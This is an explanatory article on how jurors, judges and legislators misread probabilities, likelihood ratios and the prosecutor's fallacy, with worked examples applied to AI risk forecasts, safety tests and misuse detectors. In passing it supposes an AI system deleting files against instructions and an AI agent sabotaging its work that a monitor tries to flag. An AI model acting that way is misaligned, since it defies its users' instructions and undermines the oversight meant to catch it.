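# How lay decision-makers misread probabilities, error rates and expert confidence, and how to present AI risk estimates to legislators and courts

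## AI risk numbers, mock juries and what counts as a distorted reading

Legislators, judges and jurors regularly have to act on numbers they have no training to interpret. Psychologists and legal scholars call such people lay decision-makers, and have studied for several decades how they read probabilities, error rates and statements of expert confidence. Much of this research concerns forensic evidence, such as DNA, fingerprints and footwear marks. People now use the same kinds of numbers to describe the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), and legislators heard some of them at hearings in 2026. Almost none of the experiments used AI material, so applying their findings to AI is an inference from other fields, and its strength depends on how similar the AI numbers are to those in the experiments.

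### Forecasts, evaluation results and confidence

A witness on AI risk can offer a forecast, an evaluation result, or a degree of confidence in either. All three can be percentages, but they are based on different things.

A forecast is a probability that someone assigns to a future event, such as an AI catastrophe within ten years. When the event is human extinction or something comparable, people in the field informally call the number their p(doom). In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave their probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, with the middle 90% of answers ranging from 0% to 70%. These forecasts rest on judgment, because the researchers could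 draw on arguments and their knowledge of the technology but had no record of past cases to count.

An evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do or tends to do, and its result is usually a rate. Suppose testers give a system 1,000 simulated office tasks and it deletes files against instructions in 12 of them. The rate of 1.2% comes from a count that anyone with the same system and tasks could repeat, but the count does not establish whether the rate would be the same in real offices.

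Confidence in a risk estimate can rest on arithmetic or on self-assessment. For a failure rate measured in testing, it can be calculated with a formula. Kaye and Stern (2025), in *Reference Guide on Statistics and Research Methods*, define the usual 95% confidence interval as a range of about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. Ranges built this way cover the true value about 95% of the time. For 12 failures in 1,000 runs, the range is roughly 0.5% to 1.9%. This range accounts only for chance variation from the limited number of runs, so it can be narrow even if the tasks were badly chosen. No such formula exists for a forecast of extinction, so an expert who puts a range around a p(doom) is assessing their own judgment.

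### Bayes' rule in odds form

Probability runs from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain), but statisticians disagree about what it measures. Kaye and Stern describe two camps in their guide for the Federal Judicial Center's *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), which helps US judges with complex technical evidence. Frequentists treat a probability as an empirical fact, such as the share of heads in a long run of coin tosses. Bayesians treat it as a degree of belief. Either camp can interpret a rate measured in an AI evaluation. A forecast of AI catastrophe makes sense only as a degree of belief, because nobody can repeat the same century many times and count how often a catastrophe occurs.

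Odds express a probability as a ratio, so odds of 7 to 3 in favour equal a probability of 7/10, or 70%. A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given another. Two tosses of a fair coin have a 1/4 chance of giving two heads, but a 1/3 chance given that at least one toss came up heads. The order matters, since the chance of at least one head given two heads is 1. A base rate is how common something is before anyone takes a test result into account, such as the share of all patients who have a disease.

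A likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence. It is the number of times more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if the other is. Bayes' rule combines it with what a person believed beforehand:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

If E is the evidence and H1 and H2 are the competing hypotheses, then P(H1|E)/P(H2|E) = P(H1)/P(H2) × P(E|H1)/P(E|H2). The prior odds, P(H1)/P(H2), are the odds before considering the evidence, and the posterior odds, P(H1|E)/P(H2|E), are the odds after considering it.

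Kaye and Stern give an example in which police find type A blood at a crime scene and the defendant, like 42% of the population, has type A blood. The laboratory is certain to find type A if the blood is the defendant's, and has a 0.42 probability of finding it if the blood came from someone else, so the likelihood ratio is 1/0.42, or about 2.4. (The guide gives 2.31, a slip for 2.38 that doesn't change the rounded percentages below.) A judge who started with even odds that the blood was the defendant's should now hold odds of 2.4 to 1, a probability of 70%. A judge who started at 1 to 10 should end at 2.4 to 10, or 19%. The evidence favours the prosecution equally in both cases, but the second judge should still think the blood is probably not the defendant's.

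### Distortion and the effective likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule gives a standard for judging whether a reading is distorted. A reading is distorted if the listener's belief after hearing a statement differs from what the statement supports, given what the listener believed before. The definition includes prior beliefs because people who start with different ones can disagree without misreading anything, as the two judges do when they finish 51 percentage points apart.

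Researchers measure distortion by asking for a person's odds before and after the evidence, then dividing the later odds by the earlier ones. The result is the effective likelihood ratio, the weight the person gave the evidence. Suppose a juror thinks it 20% likely (odds of 1 to 4) that a suspect left a fingerprint, and an expert then testifies to a likelihood ratio of 100. The juror's odds should rise to 100 to 4, or 96%. If the juror instead says 60%, or odds of 3 to 2, the effective likelihood ratio is 1.5 divided by 0.25, or 6. In experiments, the effective ratio is usually well below the stated one.

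A low effective ratio need not be a mistake, though. Morrison, Bali and colleagues (2025), in *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?*, reviewed 17 papers and stress that people may discount testimony they have reason to doubt. In one of the experiments they reviewed, participants who rated the expert and the methods more highly also gave the evidence more weight. That seems sensible. A juror who suspects that laboratories mix up one sample in a thousand should give a one-in-a-million match a likelihood ratio of about a thousand, not a million. The experimenter's benchmark assumes that listeners accept the stated number, which they don't have to do.

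The way researchers collect answers can also create or hide a distortion. If participants must answer in whole percentages from 1 to 99, the largest effective likelihood ratio they can express is 9,801, however strong the evidence. If the prior odds are 1 to 1 and the likelihood ratio is 30, a participant who multiplies them correctly answers 30 to 1, but so does one who ignores the prior odds and mistakes the likelihood ratio for the final odds. Morrison and colleagues also object that seven of the papers asked about guilt when the evidence concerned only the source of a trace. A juror can be sure that the defendant left a footprint but unsure that the defendant committed the crime.

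Since one number cannot capture all of comprehension, researchers in this field use five indicators, known by their initials as CASOC:

- Consistency: giving equal weight to evidence of equal strength, for example when only the wording differs.
- Sensitivity: giving more weight to stronger evidence and less to weaker evidence.
- Coherence: interpreting evidence without logical errors.
- Ability: applying a statistical principle to a new problem, beyond recalling it.
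- Orthodoxy: changing one's beliefs by the amount that Bayes' rule requires.

These come apart in practice. Someone who gives a likelihood ratio of 3,000 slightly more weight than a ratio of 30 passes on sensitivity and may fail badly on orthodoxy. Morrison and colleagues regard sensitivity as a low bar, necessary for understanding and insufficient for it. Orthodoxy is the indicator closest to distortion as defined above. (Statisticians use "sensitivity" for something else, the share of true cases that a test catches. "Detection rate" is a safer name for that.)

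### How a mock jury study works

Researchers can almost never listen to jurors deliberate, which would be the obvious way to find out how they handle numbers. *Mock Juries, Real Trials* (Ross, 2024) describes legal and institutional barriers that keep researchers out of criminal jury rooms nearly everywhere, including statutes in the United Kingdom and Canada. Ross cites one exception, a research programme that gained access to civil juries in Arizona. Researchers can survey jurors after a trial, but jurors forget, and some give the answers they think they should.

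So most researchers use simulated trials. In a mock jury study, people read or watch an invented or adapted trial and then give a verdict, a probability or both. The researchers vary some feature of the evidence between groups and compare the answers. *The Message or the Messenger*, an experiment on how people judge expert witnesses, follows this typical procedure. Participants read a transcript of a murder trial that included testimony on touch DNA, the traces people leave by handling things. They chose guilty or not guilty under wording based on California law, gave the likelihood that the defendant had committed the murder on a scale from 1% to 100%, and then rated the expert.

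Studies of likelihood ratios often question participants before the evidence as well as after it, so that researchers can calculate each person's effective ratio. In a 2025 experiment by Thompson and colleagues, which Morrison and colleagues review at length, participants watched testimony on video. The researchers varied whether the background story made the suspect look more or less likely to be the source, whether the expert gave a likelihood ratio of 30 or 3,000, and whether the expert explained what a likelihood ratio means. Comparing the eight resulting versions shows the effect of each change.

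Mock jury studies leave out much of a real trial. According to Ross, the typical mock juror sees no courtroom and meets no other jurors. Participants also know that nobody's liberty depends on their answer. *Illuminations and Shadows*, a methodological article on jury simulations, raises the same concerns, listing unrepresentative samples, thin trial materials, missing deliberation, badly chosen outcome measures, a lack of matching field data and the artificiality of role-play. A separate literature examines the lack of real consequences, including Bornstein and McCabe's *Jurors of the Absurd?* (2005).

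Research on likelihood ratios shares most of these weaknesses. All but two of the studies Morrison and colleagues reviewed presented the evidence in writing, and every study collected answers from individuals. Some used university students, and others recruited online, where an odd answer may only mean that the participant had stopped paying attention.

Mock jury studies comparing students with other adults, or written trials with videotaped ones, have mostly found small differences, but the length of the expert evidence may matter more. *Current state*, a review of research on DNA evidence, describes an experiment by Bali and Martire in which participants read an entire expert report, whereas many earlier studies had used short extracts. The wording of the conclusion, which had affected decisions in earlier work, made no significant difference. AI risk figures often reach legislators inside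 long documents, so wording effects found with short extracts may not occur there.

The other is a dispute over whether jurors believe common myths about rape. A survey programme with real jurors in England and Wales found that hardly any do, while a systematic review made up largely of mock jury research found overwhelming evidence that they do. Ross points out that 28 of the reviewed studies tested whether such beliefs made people reluctant to convict, and only two of those included any deliberation. Nobody has shown that deliberation explains the conflict, but the conflict shows that simulations and surveys of real jurors can reach opposite conclusions on an important question.

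Mock-jury studies are most reliable for comparing ways of presenting the same evidence. If two randomly assigned groups read the same case with the same likelihood ratio in different words, a difference between their answers is good evidence about the effect of the wording. The studies are less reliable for estimating the absolute size of an error, since real jurors have longer to think and can correct one another. The lack of deliberation matters less for a judge sitting alone, who decides as an individual, as the participants did. Legislators fall somewhere between judges and juries because they have staff, colleagues and months to reconsider, so the results apply less directly to them than to judges.

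### Why DNA, and how far AI resembles it

Forensic evidence dominates this research largely because US courts came to require statistics with DNA evidence. In the first criminal cases with DNA profiles, from 1986, courts readily admitted the laboratories' findings. Experts from several disciplines then raised doubts about the laboratories' work. As the disputes went on, courts began to demand a more exact statement of how well the profiles could tell people apart than they had required for any other common forensic technique. Many refused to admit evidence of a match without the random match probability, which is the chance that a person picked at random would match the trace from the crime scene. In a 1991 Massachusetts case the probability was 1 in 59 million, and the state's highest court worried that such evidence had "an aura of infallibility".

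The National Research Council's *The Evaluation of Forensic DNA Evidence* (1996), a report by a committee of US scientists and lawyers, describes fears among courts and defendants that jurors would be overawed by tiny numbers, mistake the chance of a random match for the chance of innocence, and forget about laboratory error. The committee found little research to confirm or dispel these fears. Several studies with mock jurors suggested that people give statistical evidence too little weight, but almost nobody had tested probabilities as extreme as those in DNA cases. In its chapter on the law, the committee formally recommended only behavioural research on how people misinterpret DNA evidence and which ways of presenting it help.

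DNA evidence also suits experiments because it gives researchers a benchmark for scoring answers. Where a profile either matches or does not, the likelihood ratio is 1 divided by the random match probability, so a probability of 1 in a million gives a ratio of a million.

An AI forecast offers no such benchmark. A random match probability rests on a reference population whose DNA profiles geneticists have sampled and counted. No one can sample civilizations that built advanced AI and count how many ended in disaster. Laboratories can also test themselves repeatedly on samples of known origin, whereas a catastrophe that ends humanity can happen only once. Kauk's own study shows how easily repetition can mislead. Kauk put the researchers' question to 241 AI models, five times each, and got a median of 10%, with the middle 90% of models between 3.5% and 15.8%. That looks much more precise than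 the human answers, but it comes from repeating the question, not from observing repeated trials of the event. Kauk adds that the models' answers are not independent judgments and probably echo their training data, which may include published polls of experts.

When a risk estimate can't be based on a count of past cases, it depends heavily on who answers and on the exact question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a public event at Harvard University, which used a question adapted from an earlier survey of AI researchers. The audience's median answer before the event was in the 40% to 60% band, while the researchers' median was 5%. The audience had chosen to attend, they picked from bands while the researchers wrote in a number, the wording of the question differed slightly, and AI had advanced for more than two years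 between the surveys. How much of the gap each difference explains is unknown.

Forecasts can also describe different events. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel of 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% probability of causing catastrophic harm within five years on current trends, with catastrophic defined as on the scale of more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A listener who compares that 10% with the researchers' 5% is comparing a large disaster by a set date with the end of human control at no stated date. Forecasts change quickly as well. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, reports that the median year by which researchers expected a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047 between surveys in 2022 and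 2023.

Forecasts are still not arbitrary. Kaye and Stern point out that degrees of belief must obey the same mathematical rules as frequencies, so a forecaster who thinks a catastrophe more likely by 2030 than by 2040 has made an error that anyone can identify. Forensic science also has plenty of subjective numbers. Morrison and colleagues cite a study in which handwriting examiners estimated how often particular features occur and missed the true frequency by 20 percentage points on average. Unlike forecasts of a catastrophe, those estimates could be checked against a true frequency.

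Another difference limits how far the research on distortion applies to AI forecasts. A DNA analyst usually reports the strength of the evidence and leaves the prior odds to the court. A forecaster who says 5% has already combined a prior with everything they know, and reports only the result. A legislator who thought the risk was 1% and now hears 5% has no stated likelihood ratio to multiply by. How far the legislator should move depends on how much the forecaster knows that the legislator does not, and reasonable people will differ on that. The effective likelihood ratio therefore can't be used to judge whether the legislator's new belief is right or wrong. Researchers can still check whether the legislator understood the forecast's number, event and time span.

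Evaluation results are much closer to the forensic case. They come from repeated trials, and when testers know the right answers, they can calculate a likelihood ratio. For a test with a yes-or-no outcome, Kaye and Stern give this ratio as the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate, which is the share of cases without the condition that the test flags. If a monitor flags 95% of the sessions in which an AI agent sabotages its work and 2% of the harmless ones, a flag from it has a likelihood ratio of 47.5. A researcher could score a judge's reading of that flag as earlier researchers scored readings of fingerprint evidence.

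The resemblance holds only as far as the test cases are like the real ones. Kaye and Stern warn that an algorithm needs testing on data from other sources, not just on held-back data from the same source, and needs testing again as conditions change. They give the example of AI tools for diagnosing COVID-19 from chest scans. Many of the researchers had unknowingly used scans of children as examples of healthy lungs, and the tools had learned to recognize children. An error rate measured on those scans would have accurately shown how well the tools recognized children, not how well they diagnosed COVID-19.

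Bayes' rule also shows how an evaluation result should change a forecast. Suppose a legislator thinks a new AI system is 5% likely to be dangerous, which is odds of 1 to 19, and then learns that it failed a safety test. If dangerous systems fail that test four times as often as safe ones, the odds become 4 to 19, or a probability of about 17%. The calculation requires the failure rates of both dangerous and safe systems, and a result such as 12 failures in 1,000 runs provides neither.

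## Reading a conditional probability backwards

Many people skip that calculation and use a rate from the test as their answer. They hear that 95% of safe systems pass a safety test and conclude that a system that passes is 95% likely to be safe. But the 95% is the probability that a safe system passes, not the probability that a system that passes is safe. Lawyers call this kind of reversal the prosecutor's fallacy, and psychologists have studied it in court evidence since the 1980s.

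### The prosecutor's fallacy

Thompson and Schumann (1987), in *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials*, named the fallacy after one of them discussed blood evidence with an experienced deputy district attorney. Suppose the defendant and the perpetrator share a blood type that 10% of the population has. The prosecutor reasoned roughly like this:

1. If the defendant is innocent, there is a 10% chance that he has this blood type.
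2. So there is a 10% chance that he is innocent.
3. So there is a 90% chance that he is guilty.

The first step is correct, but the second reverses the conditional probability. Thompson and Schumann illustrate the mistake with briefcases. Suppose every lawyer owns one, and so does one person in ten in the general population. By the prosecutor's logic, a man with a briefcase is 90% likely to be a lawyer. He probably isn't, because non-lawyers so outnumber lawyers that they own most of the briefcases.

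The size of the error depends on the juror's prior. A juror who thought guilt 20% likely before the blood evidence had odds of 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio is 10, so the odds should rise to 10 to 4, a probability of 71%, which is well short of the fallacy's 90%. For a juror who started at 50%, the correct answer is 91%, so the fallacy makes almost no difference. For one who started at 80%, the correct answer is 98%, so the fallacy favours the defence.

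Thompson and Schumann add that the two answers are often nearly the same when the matching characteristic is very rare. They can still differ greatly when the prior is tiny too. If all the police know about a man is that he is one of a million people who could have left a trace, a match with a probability of 1 in a million brings the odds that he left it only to about even, while the backward reading puts them at a million to one.

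Doctors make a closely related mistake. Thompson and Schumann describe a study by Eddy in which doctors learned that a test is positive in 90% of patients with a tumour. Most concluded that a patient with a positive test had a 90% chance of having a tumour. The doctors took the detection rate as the answer, while the prosecutor subtracted the false-positive rate from 100%, and neither used the base rate.

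With DNA evidence, people often make this error about the source of the trace, before they consider guilt. An expert testifies that a random person has a 1 in a million chance of matching, and listeners take this to mean there is a 1 in a million chance that the DNA came from someone other than the defendant. Thompson and Newman (2015), in *Lay Understanding of Forensic Statistics*, point out that more than 300 people in a country the size of the United States might match. The DNA alone can't show which of them left the trace, although other evidence may.

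Judges and experts make this mistake as well as jurors. *Communicating Statistical DNA Evidence* (Lindsey, Hertwig and Gigerenzer, 2003) quotes a Texas trial transcript in which the frequency of a DNA profile was presented as "a one in 5 billion chance that anybody else could have committed the crime". It also cites an Arkansas court opinion that described such a figure as the probability that someone else left the trace.

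### People v. Collins and Tribe's objection

The best-known courtroom example, *People v. Collins*, is older than DNA evidence. The Supreme Court of California decided it in 1968. Someone had robbed a woman in Los Angeles, and witnesses described a blonde woman with a ponytail who ran from the scene and a Black man with a beard and moustache who drove her away in a partly yellow car. Police arrested a couple who fitted the description.

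At the trial, the prosecutor called a college mathematics instructor to explain that the probability of several independent events occurring together is the product of their probabilities. The prosecutor then suggested six figures, including 1 in 10 for a partly yellow car, 1 in 4 for a man with a moustache and 1 in 1,000 for an interracial couple in a car. The product of all six was 1 in 12 million. The prosecutor treated this as the chance that the defendants were innocent, and the jury convicted them.

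The court reversed the man's conviction. Nobody had offered evidence for the six figures, and the features were not independent, since many men with beards also have moustaches. Even if the figure of 1 in 12 million had been correct, it would have been the chance that a random couple fitted the description, not the chance that this couple was innocent. The court calculated that if 12 million couples could have been in the area and at least one fitted the description, the probability that at least one other did too was more than 40%.

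Three years later the law professor Laurence Tribe published *Trial by Mathematics*, an influential argument against using probability calculations to decide guilt. Tribe worried that jurors would give too much weight to numerical evidence at the expense of evidence that is hard to quantify, such as a witness's credibility. Others thought jurors would give statistics too little weight. According to Thompson and Schumann, no study had directly tested how people evaluate statistical evidence, so they ran two experiments.

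### The defence attorney's fallacy

The experiments also covered an opposite error, which Thompson and Schumann first heard from a criminal defence attorney. Suppose the shared blood type occurs in 1% of people. In a city of a million, about 10,000 people have that type, so the attorney argues that the match only places the defendant in a very large group and that the jury should ignore it.

The count of 10,000 is right. The mistake is to treat the other 9,999 people as suspects too, when the other evidence in the case points to almost none of them. The match has a likelihood ratio of 100, so a juror who thought the defendant 10% likely to be guilty should move to about 92%. Jurors who commit the defence attorney's fallacy stay at 10%. Thompson and Schumann think several appellate judges have reasoned this way, and give *People v. Robinson* (1970) as an example.

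### What Thompson and Schumann found

In the first experiment, 144 undergraduates read about a robber in a ski mask who held up a liquor store. Police caught a man nearby whose height, weight and clothing matched the clerk's description, and they found the mask and the money in a trash can. The students estimated the probability that he was guilty. They then read that his hair was indistinguishable under a microscope from a hair in the mask, and estimated the probability again.

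Half the students read that there was only a 2% chance of such a match if the defendant were innocent. The other half read that 2% of people have hair like this, which would be about 20,000 people in a city of a million. These statements give the same rate, but the answers differed:

| | "2% chance if innocent" | "2% of people, 20,000 in the city" |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor's fallacy | 16 of 72 (22%) | 3 of 72 (4%) |
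| Defence attorney's fallacy | 6 of 72 (8%) | 12 of 72 (17%) |
| Average final probability of guilt | 72% | 53% |

The difference in how often students committed the prosecutor's fallacy was statistically significant, while the difference for the defence attorney's fallacy was only marginally significant. Overall, 13% of the students committed each fallacy.

Thompson and Schumann counted a student as committing the prosecutor's fallacy if the final answer was exactly 98%. This rule could misclassify some correct answers, because a student who started with a 50% probability of guilt and applied Bayes' rule would also reach 98%. But the students' explanations suggest that many of them did commit the fallacy. Some who answered 98% said it followed directly from the 2% rate, and others said there was only a 2% chance that someone else had committed the crime.

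The second experiment tested whether people could spot the fallacies in an argument. Another 73 students read about a murder in which a detective thought a suspect 10% likely to be guilty. The detective then learned that the suspect and the killer shared a blood type found in only 1% of people. Each student read a prosecution argument and a defence argument, each containing one of the fallacies. About 68% judged the defence argument correct and 29% the prosecution argument. Only 16 students (22%) recognised that both were wrong.

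The students also said how far the detective should revise the 10% estimate. At least once, 66% said it shouldn't change at all, while only 4% gave the prosecutor's answer of 99%. Of the 37 who had so far read only the prosecution argument, 18 left the estimate at 10%. Thompson and Schumann suspect that these students sensed something wrong with the argument and disregarded the blood evidence as well. If so, an expert who overstates what a number shows may lead some listeners to ignore the number.

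These results only partly support Tribe. Some people overrated the statistics, but many more underrated them, as participants in later studies usually have. Thompson and Schumann still consider overrating the greater danger when a court is deciding whether to admit a statistic, because a jury that ignores it is no worse off than one that never heard it. That argument applies less well to a legislature considering AI risk, because legislatures have no rule for excluding evidence and can do harm by underreacting as well as by overreacting.

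### How common the fallacy is

The measured rate of the prosecutor's fallacy depends heavily on the task. Few people commit it when they give their own probabilities before and after the evidence. Morrison and colleagues report rates of 2% to 9% in one such study, by Nance and Morris. In the 2025 video experiment by Thompson and colleagues, the rate was 17% without an explanation of likelihood ratios and 13% with one, so the explanation did not clearly help.

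The rates are much higher when researchers show people a fallacious statement and ask whether it is correct. In Thompson and Newman's experiment with 541 people recruited online, 86% of those who had read a numerical likelihood ratio accepted at least one of two versions of the fallacy, compared with 78% of those given a random match probability and 26% of those given a verbal description of the evidence's strength. Morrison and colleagues suspect that many participants accepted a statement because it resembled the testimony they had just read. This is plausible, since people who had seen a likelihood ratio tended to accept the version of the fallacy written as a ratio.

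The high rates may still matter for hearings and trials, where advocates and journalists often restate an expert's number in similar words. A listener who would never commit the fallacy unprompted may not notice when someone else does. Thompson and Newman also found that fallacious readings were associated with verdicts and with the weight people gave the evidence, so the errors were probably not just careless answers on a questionnaire.

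Professionals seem to make this mistake too. In *The interpretation of forensic conclusions by professionals and students*, van Straalen, de Poot and colleagues (2023) gave short fingerprint reports to 96 students and to 269 Dutch police investigators, prosecutors, defence lawyers and judges. The reports differed only in their conclusions. Participants were asked whether it followed that there was "more than a 50% chance" that the print was the suspect's. The researchers scored "no" as correct, because the reports gave the strength of the evidence but not the prior probability. Participants answered correctly for 27% of the reports, and for 9% of those with strong conclusions.

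The 9% probably exaggerates the problem because, as Morrison and colleagues point out, participants may reasonably have combined the report with their own prior odds. Some of the strong reports gave a likelihood ratio of 5 million, so anyone whose prior odds were better than 1 to 5 million should conclude that the suspect was more likely than not the source.

Answers to another question show misreading more clearly. Participants were asked whether it was impossible for the print to be someone else's. They correctly answered "no" for 66% of the reports that gave a likelihood ratio of 5 million and 54% of the reports that simply declared an identification.

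Professionals and students did about equally well overall. On questions about the uncertainty of the evidence, legal professionals got 82% right and police investigators 66%. Van Straalen and colleagues note that people who read forensic reports rarely get feedback on whether they understood them, so even experienced readers may just repeat the same mistakes. *The interpretation of forensic conclusions by criminal justice professionals*, an earlier paper on the same 269 people, found that they got about a quarter of the questions wrong and overestimated their own understanding. *Statistics in the Jury Box*, which reports a jury experiment with mitochondrial DNA, summarizes earlier studies in which students, mock jurors and legal professionals tended to misjudge match statistics.

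### Natural frequencies

The best-tested remedy is to restate the probabilities as counts of cases. Hoffrage, Lindsey and colleagues (2000), in *Communicating Statistical Information*, illustrate it with a screening test for bowel cancer. In the usual format, 0.3% of people have the cancer, the test detects 50% of cases, and it wrongly flags 3% of healthy people. To find out how many people with a positive test have cancer, one can convert these rates in four steps:

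1. Choose a population, say 10,000 people, and use the base rate. Of these, 30 have the cancer.
2. Apply the detection rate. Of the 30, 15 test positive.
3. Apply the false-positive rate to everyone else. Of the other 9,970, about 300 test positive.
4. Compare the true positives with all the positives. The answer is 15 out of 315, or about 5%.

Only 1 of 24 physicians answered correctly when given percentages, compared with 16 of 24 other physicians given counts. Such mistakes can reach patients. Hoffrage and colleagues sent a man at low risk of HIV to 20 German public health centres, where 15 of the 20 counsellors told him that if he tested positive, it was 99.9% or 100% certain that he had the virus. The published rates at the time implied a chance of about 50%, because false positives were about as common as infections among low-risk men.

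The same approach helped legal readers. Hoffrage and colleagues gave two rape case files to 27 professionals who would soon qualify as judges and to 127 advanced law students. In each file, the defendant's DNA matched the trace, and there was little other evidence against him. An expert reported that the profile occurred in 1 person in a million and that laboratories wrongly report a match about 0.3% of the time.

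| | Percentages | Natural frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals who correctly inferred the probability that the defendant was the source | 13% | 68% |
| Students who did | under 1% | 44% |
| Guilty verdicts, professionals | 45% | 32% |
| Guilty verdicts, students | 55% | 33% |

The same people did better when given counts, even without training, and they convicted less often. But the group of professionals was small, and nearly a third of them still got the answer wrong when given counts.

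Later results suggest the usual benefit is more modest. In a 2017 meta-analysis, McDowell and Jacobs found that about 24% of participants solved such problems with natural frequencies, compared with 4% with probabilities. The relative improvement is large, but about three-quarters of people still answered wrongly. A presenter who has worked through the four steps should therefore give the result as well as the counts.

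Researchers have also disagreed about whether natural frequencies help. A Cochrane review concluded that health professionals and patients understood them better than probabilities, while an article published the same year in *Annals of Internal Medicine* concluded that they were not the best format for the benefits and harms of treatments. Gigerenzer (2011), in *What are natural frequencies?*, attributes the conflict to different definitions of the term.

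Lindsey and colleagues define natural frequencies as counts from a single population that keep their original numerators and denominators. "15 of the 315 people who tested positive" qualifies because the counts already reflect the base rate. "1 in 1,000 people would match" gives only one rate, so the reader still has to find a base rate and combine the two.

Wording a single rate as a frequency can also push readers towards the defence attorney's fallacy. Jonathan Koehler gave two groups of mock jurors the same DNA evidence, worded differently. Times Higher Education reports that 56% thought the defendant was 99% likely to be the source when the wording stressed the defendant's own chance of matching by coincidence, compared with 10% when it stressed how many other people would match. Lindsey and colleagues explain that evidence seems weaker when readers can easily imagine others who would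 match. Full natural frequencies are less likely to sway readers in this way because they include the true positives alongside the false ones.

### A misuse detector

The inference from these experiments to AI is fairly safe for automated detectors, because a detector that flags suspicious use of an AI system has the same structure as a medical screening test. Take an invented example. An AI company runs a detector that flags 95% of the sessions in which someone misuses its system and 2% of the harmless ones. One session in 1,000 involves misuse. In 100,000 sessions, the company would see:

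| | Misuse | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 1,998 | 2,093 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 97,902 | 97,907 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 2,093 flags are right, or about 4.5%. A legislator who makes the physicians' mistake would think a flagged user is 95% likely to be misusing the system, and one who reasons like the deputy district attorney would say 98%. Either might vote to require companies to suspend every flagged user, which would lead to suspensions over about 21 harmless sessions for each case of misuse.

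The detector is still useful for choosing which sessions to review, even though more than 95% of its flags are false. A flag raises the probability of misuse from 0.1% to 4.5%, which is too low to justify a penalty, but investigators who check the 2,093 flagged sessions will find 95 of the 100 that involve misuse.

The share of correct flags also changes with the setting, even if the detector doesn't. If 1 in 50 sessions involved misuse, the detector would flag 1,900 bad sessions and 1,960 harmless ones per 100,000, so about 49% of its flags would be right. A company could truthfully report the same detection and false-positive rates in both settings, so a court that hears only those two rates can't tell whether a flag has a 4.5% or a 49% chance of being right.

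A second detector with the same rates would help a lot if its errors were independent of the first one's. In the original setting, a session that both flagged would then be about 69% likely to involve misuse. But two detectors trained on similar data may well make the same mistakes, and multiplying their rates would then repeat the prosecutor's error with the beard and the moustache.

### A passed safety test

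Suppose, again with invented figures, that 95% of safe models and 60% of unsafe models pass a safety test. Before a new model is tested, a regulator thinks it is 20% likely to be unsafe. The model then passes. Out of 1,000 models with the same 20% risk, we would expect 200 to be unsafe and 800 to be safe. Of these, 120 unsafe models and 760 safe ones would pass. So 120 of the 880 models that pass would be unsafe, which means the regulator should now think the new model is about 14% likely to be unsafe.

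Someone who reads the 95% backwards would put the risk at 5%. A pass deserves little weight, because unsafe models usually pass too. Safe models pass 95% of the time and unsafe models 60%, so the likelihood ratio in favour of safety is about 1.6. A failure would have been much more informative. Of the 120 models that fail, 80 are unsafe and 40 are safe, so a model that fails has a 67% chance of being unsafe.

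The missing number is the pass rate of unsafe models. If only 10% of them passed, the risk after a pass would be about 2.6%, and if 95% of them passed, it would stay at 20%. "95% of safe models pass" is true in both cases. To estimate the pass rate of unsafe models, testers need a set of models they already know are unsafe and that resemble the unsafe ones a developer might produce by accident.

The research on natural frequencies applies less directly to this example than to the detector. A company can audit a sample of sessions to estimate how many involve misuse, but the regulator's 20% is a judgment, and the 1,000 models are imaginary. Expressing that judgment as counts could make it look like data. One way to avoid this is to label the starting figure as an assumption and show the result for several values. With the same test, a regulator who starts at 5% should end at about 3%, and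 one who starts at 50% should end at about 39%.

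## How much weight listeners give to strong and weak evidence

People rarely change their minds by exactly the amount that Bayes' rule justifies. In most experiments, those who hear a very large likelihood ratio change their minds much less than they should. Tribe and many courts had feared the opposite, that impressive numbers would overwhelm jurors.

The shortfall can change the outcome of a case. Suppose a juror puts the odds that a suspect left a trace at 1 to 10, or about 9%, and an expert then reports a likelihood ratio of 1,000. The odds should rise to 1,000 to 10, or 99%. If the juror instead treats the evidence as though the ratio were only 8, the odds rise to 8 to 10, or 44%, and the juror still thinks someone else probably left the trace.

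### How far the stated number shrinks

Nine of the 17 papers that Morrison and colleagues reviewed compared people's changes of belief with Bayes' rule. In all but one, the average effective ratio was weaker than the stated one, usually by a wide margin. A stated ratio of 25 produced median effective ratios between 4.5 and 9 in an experiment by Nance and Morris, and a ratio of at least 4,000 produced a median of 7 in another. A ratio of a million often had a median effective value below 10. (The possible exception is a 2016 paper by Bayer and colleagues, whose answer scales were so inconsistent that the reviewers could not tell how the effective ratios had been calculated.)

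Experts in these studies gave a likelihood ratio, a random match probability or a phrase such as "strong support", and no format consistently brought listeners' judgments closer to Bayes' rule than the others did. Charts for converting prior beliefs into posterior ones did not clearly help, nor did the one attempt to teach participants what a likelihood ratio means.

People usually give more weight to a larger number, but most studies tested only two values, one fairly low and one high, so the results may overstate how sensitive people are to its size. In an experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues that tested five values, participants gave about equal weight to ratios of 5 and 55. They gave more weight to 550, but no more to 5,500 or 550,000 than to 550. Morrison and colleagues suggest that responses jump between 100 and 450 and stay roughly flat below and above that range.

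They formed this hypothesis after looking at the results, and they recommend testing it with at least two values on each side of the jump. If it is right, listeners sort evidence into "some" and "a lot" and ignore most of the other information. That loss would be serious, because the juror who starts at odds of 1 to 10 should reach 33% with a ratio of 5 and 85% with a ratio of 55.

### The same number for DNA and for a shoeprint

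Many of the 541 people in Thompson and Newman's experiment accepted fallacious statements about the evidence. Participants also gave verdicts and estimates of guilt in a case about a woman who was assaulted at home and did not get a good look at her attacker's face. The defendant had been near the scene, but he didn't fit her first description and had a seemingly credible alibi. Participants first read that a forensic test had been inconclusive, and only 3.6% voted guilty.

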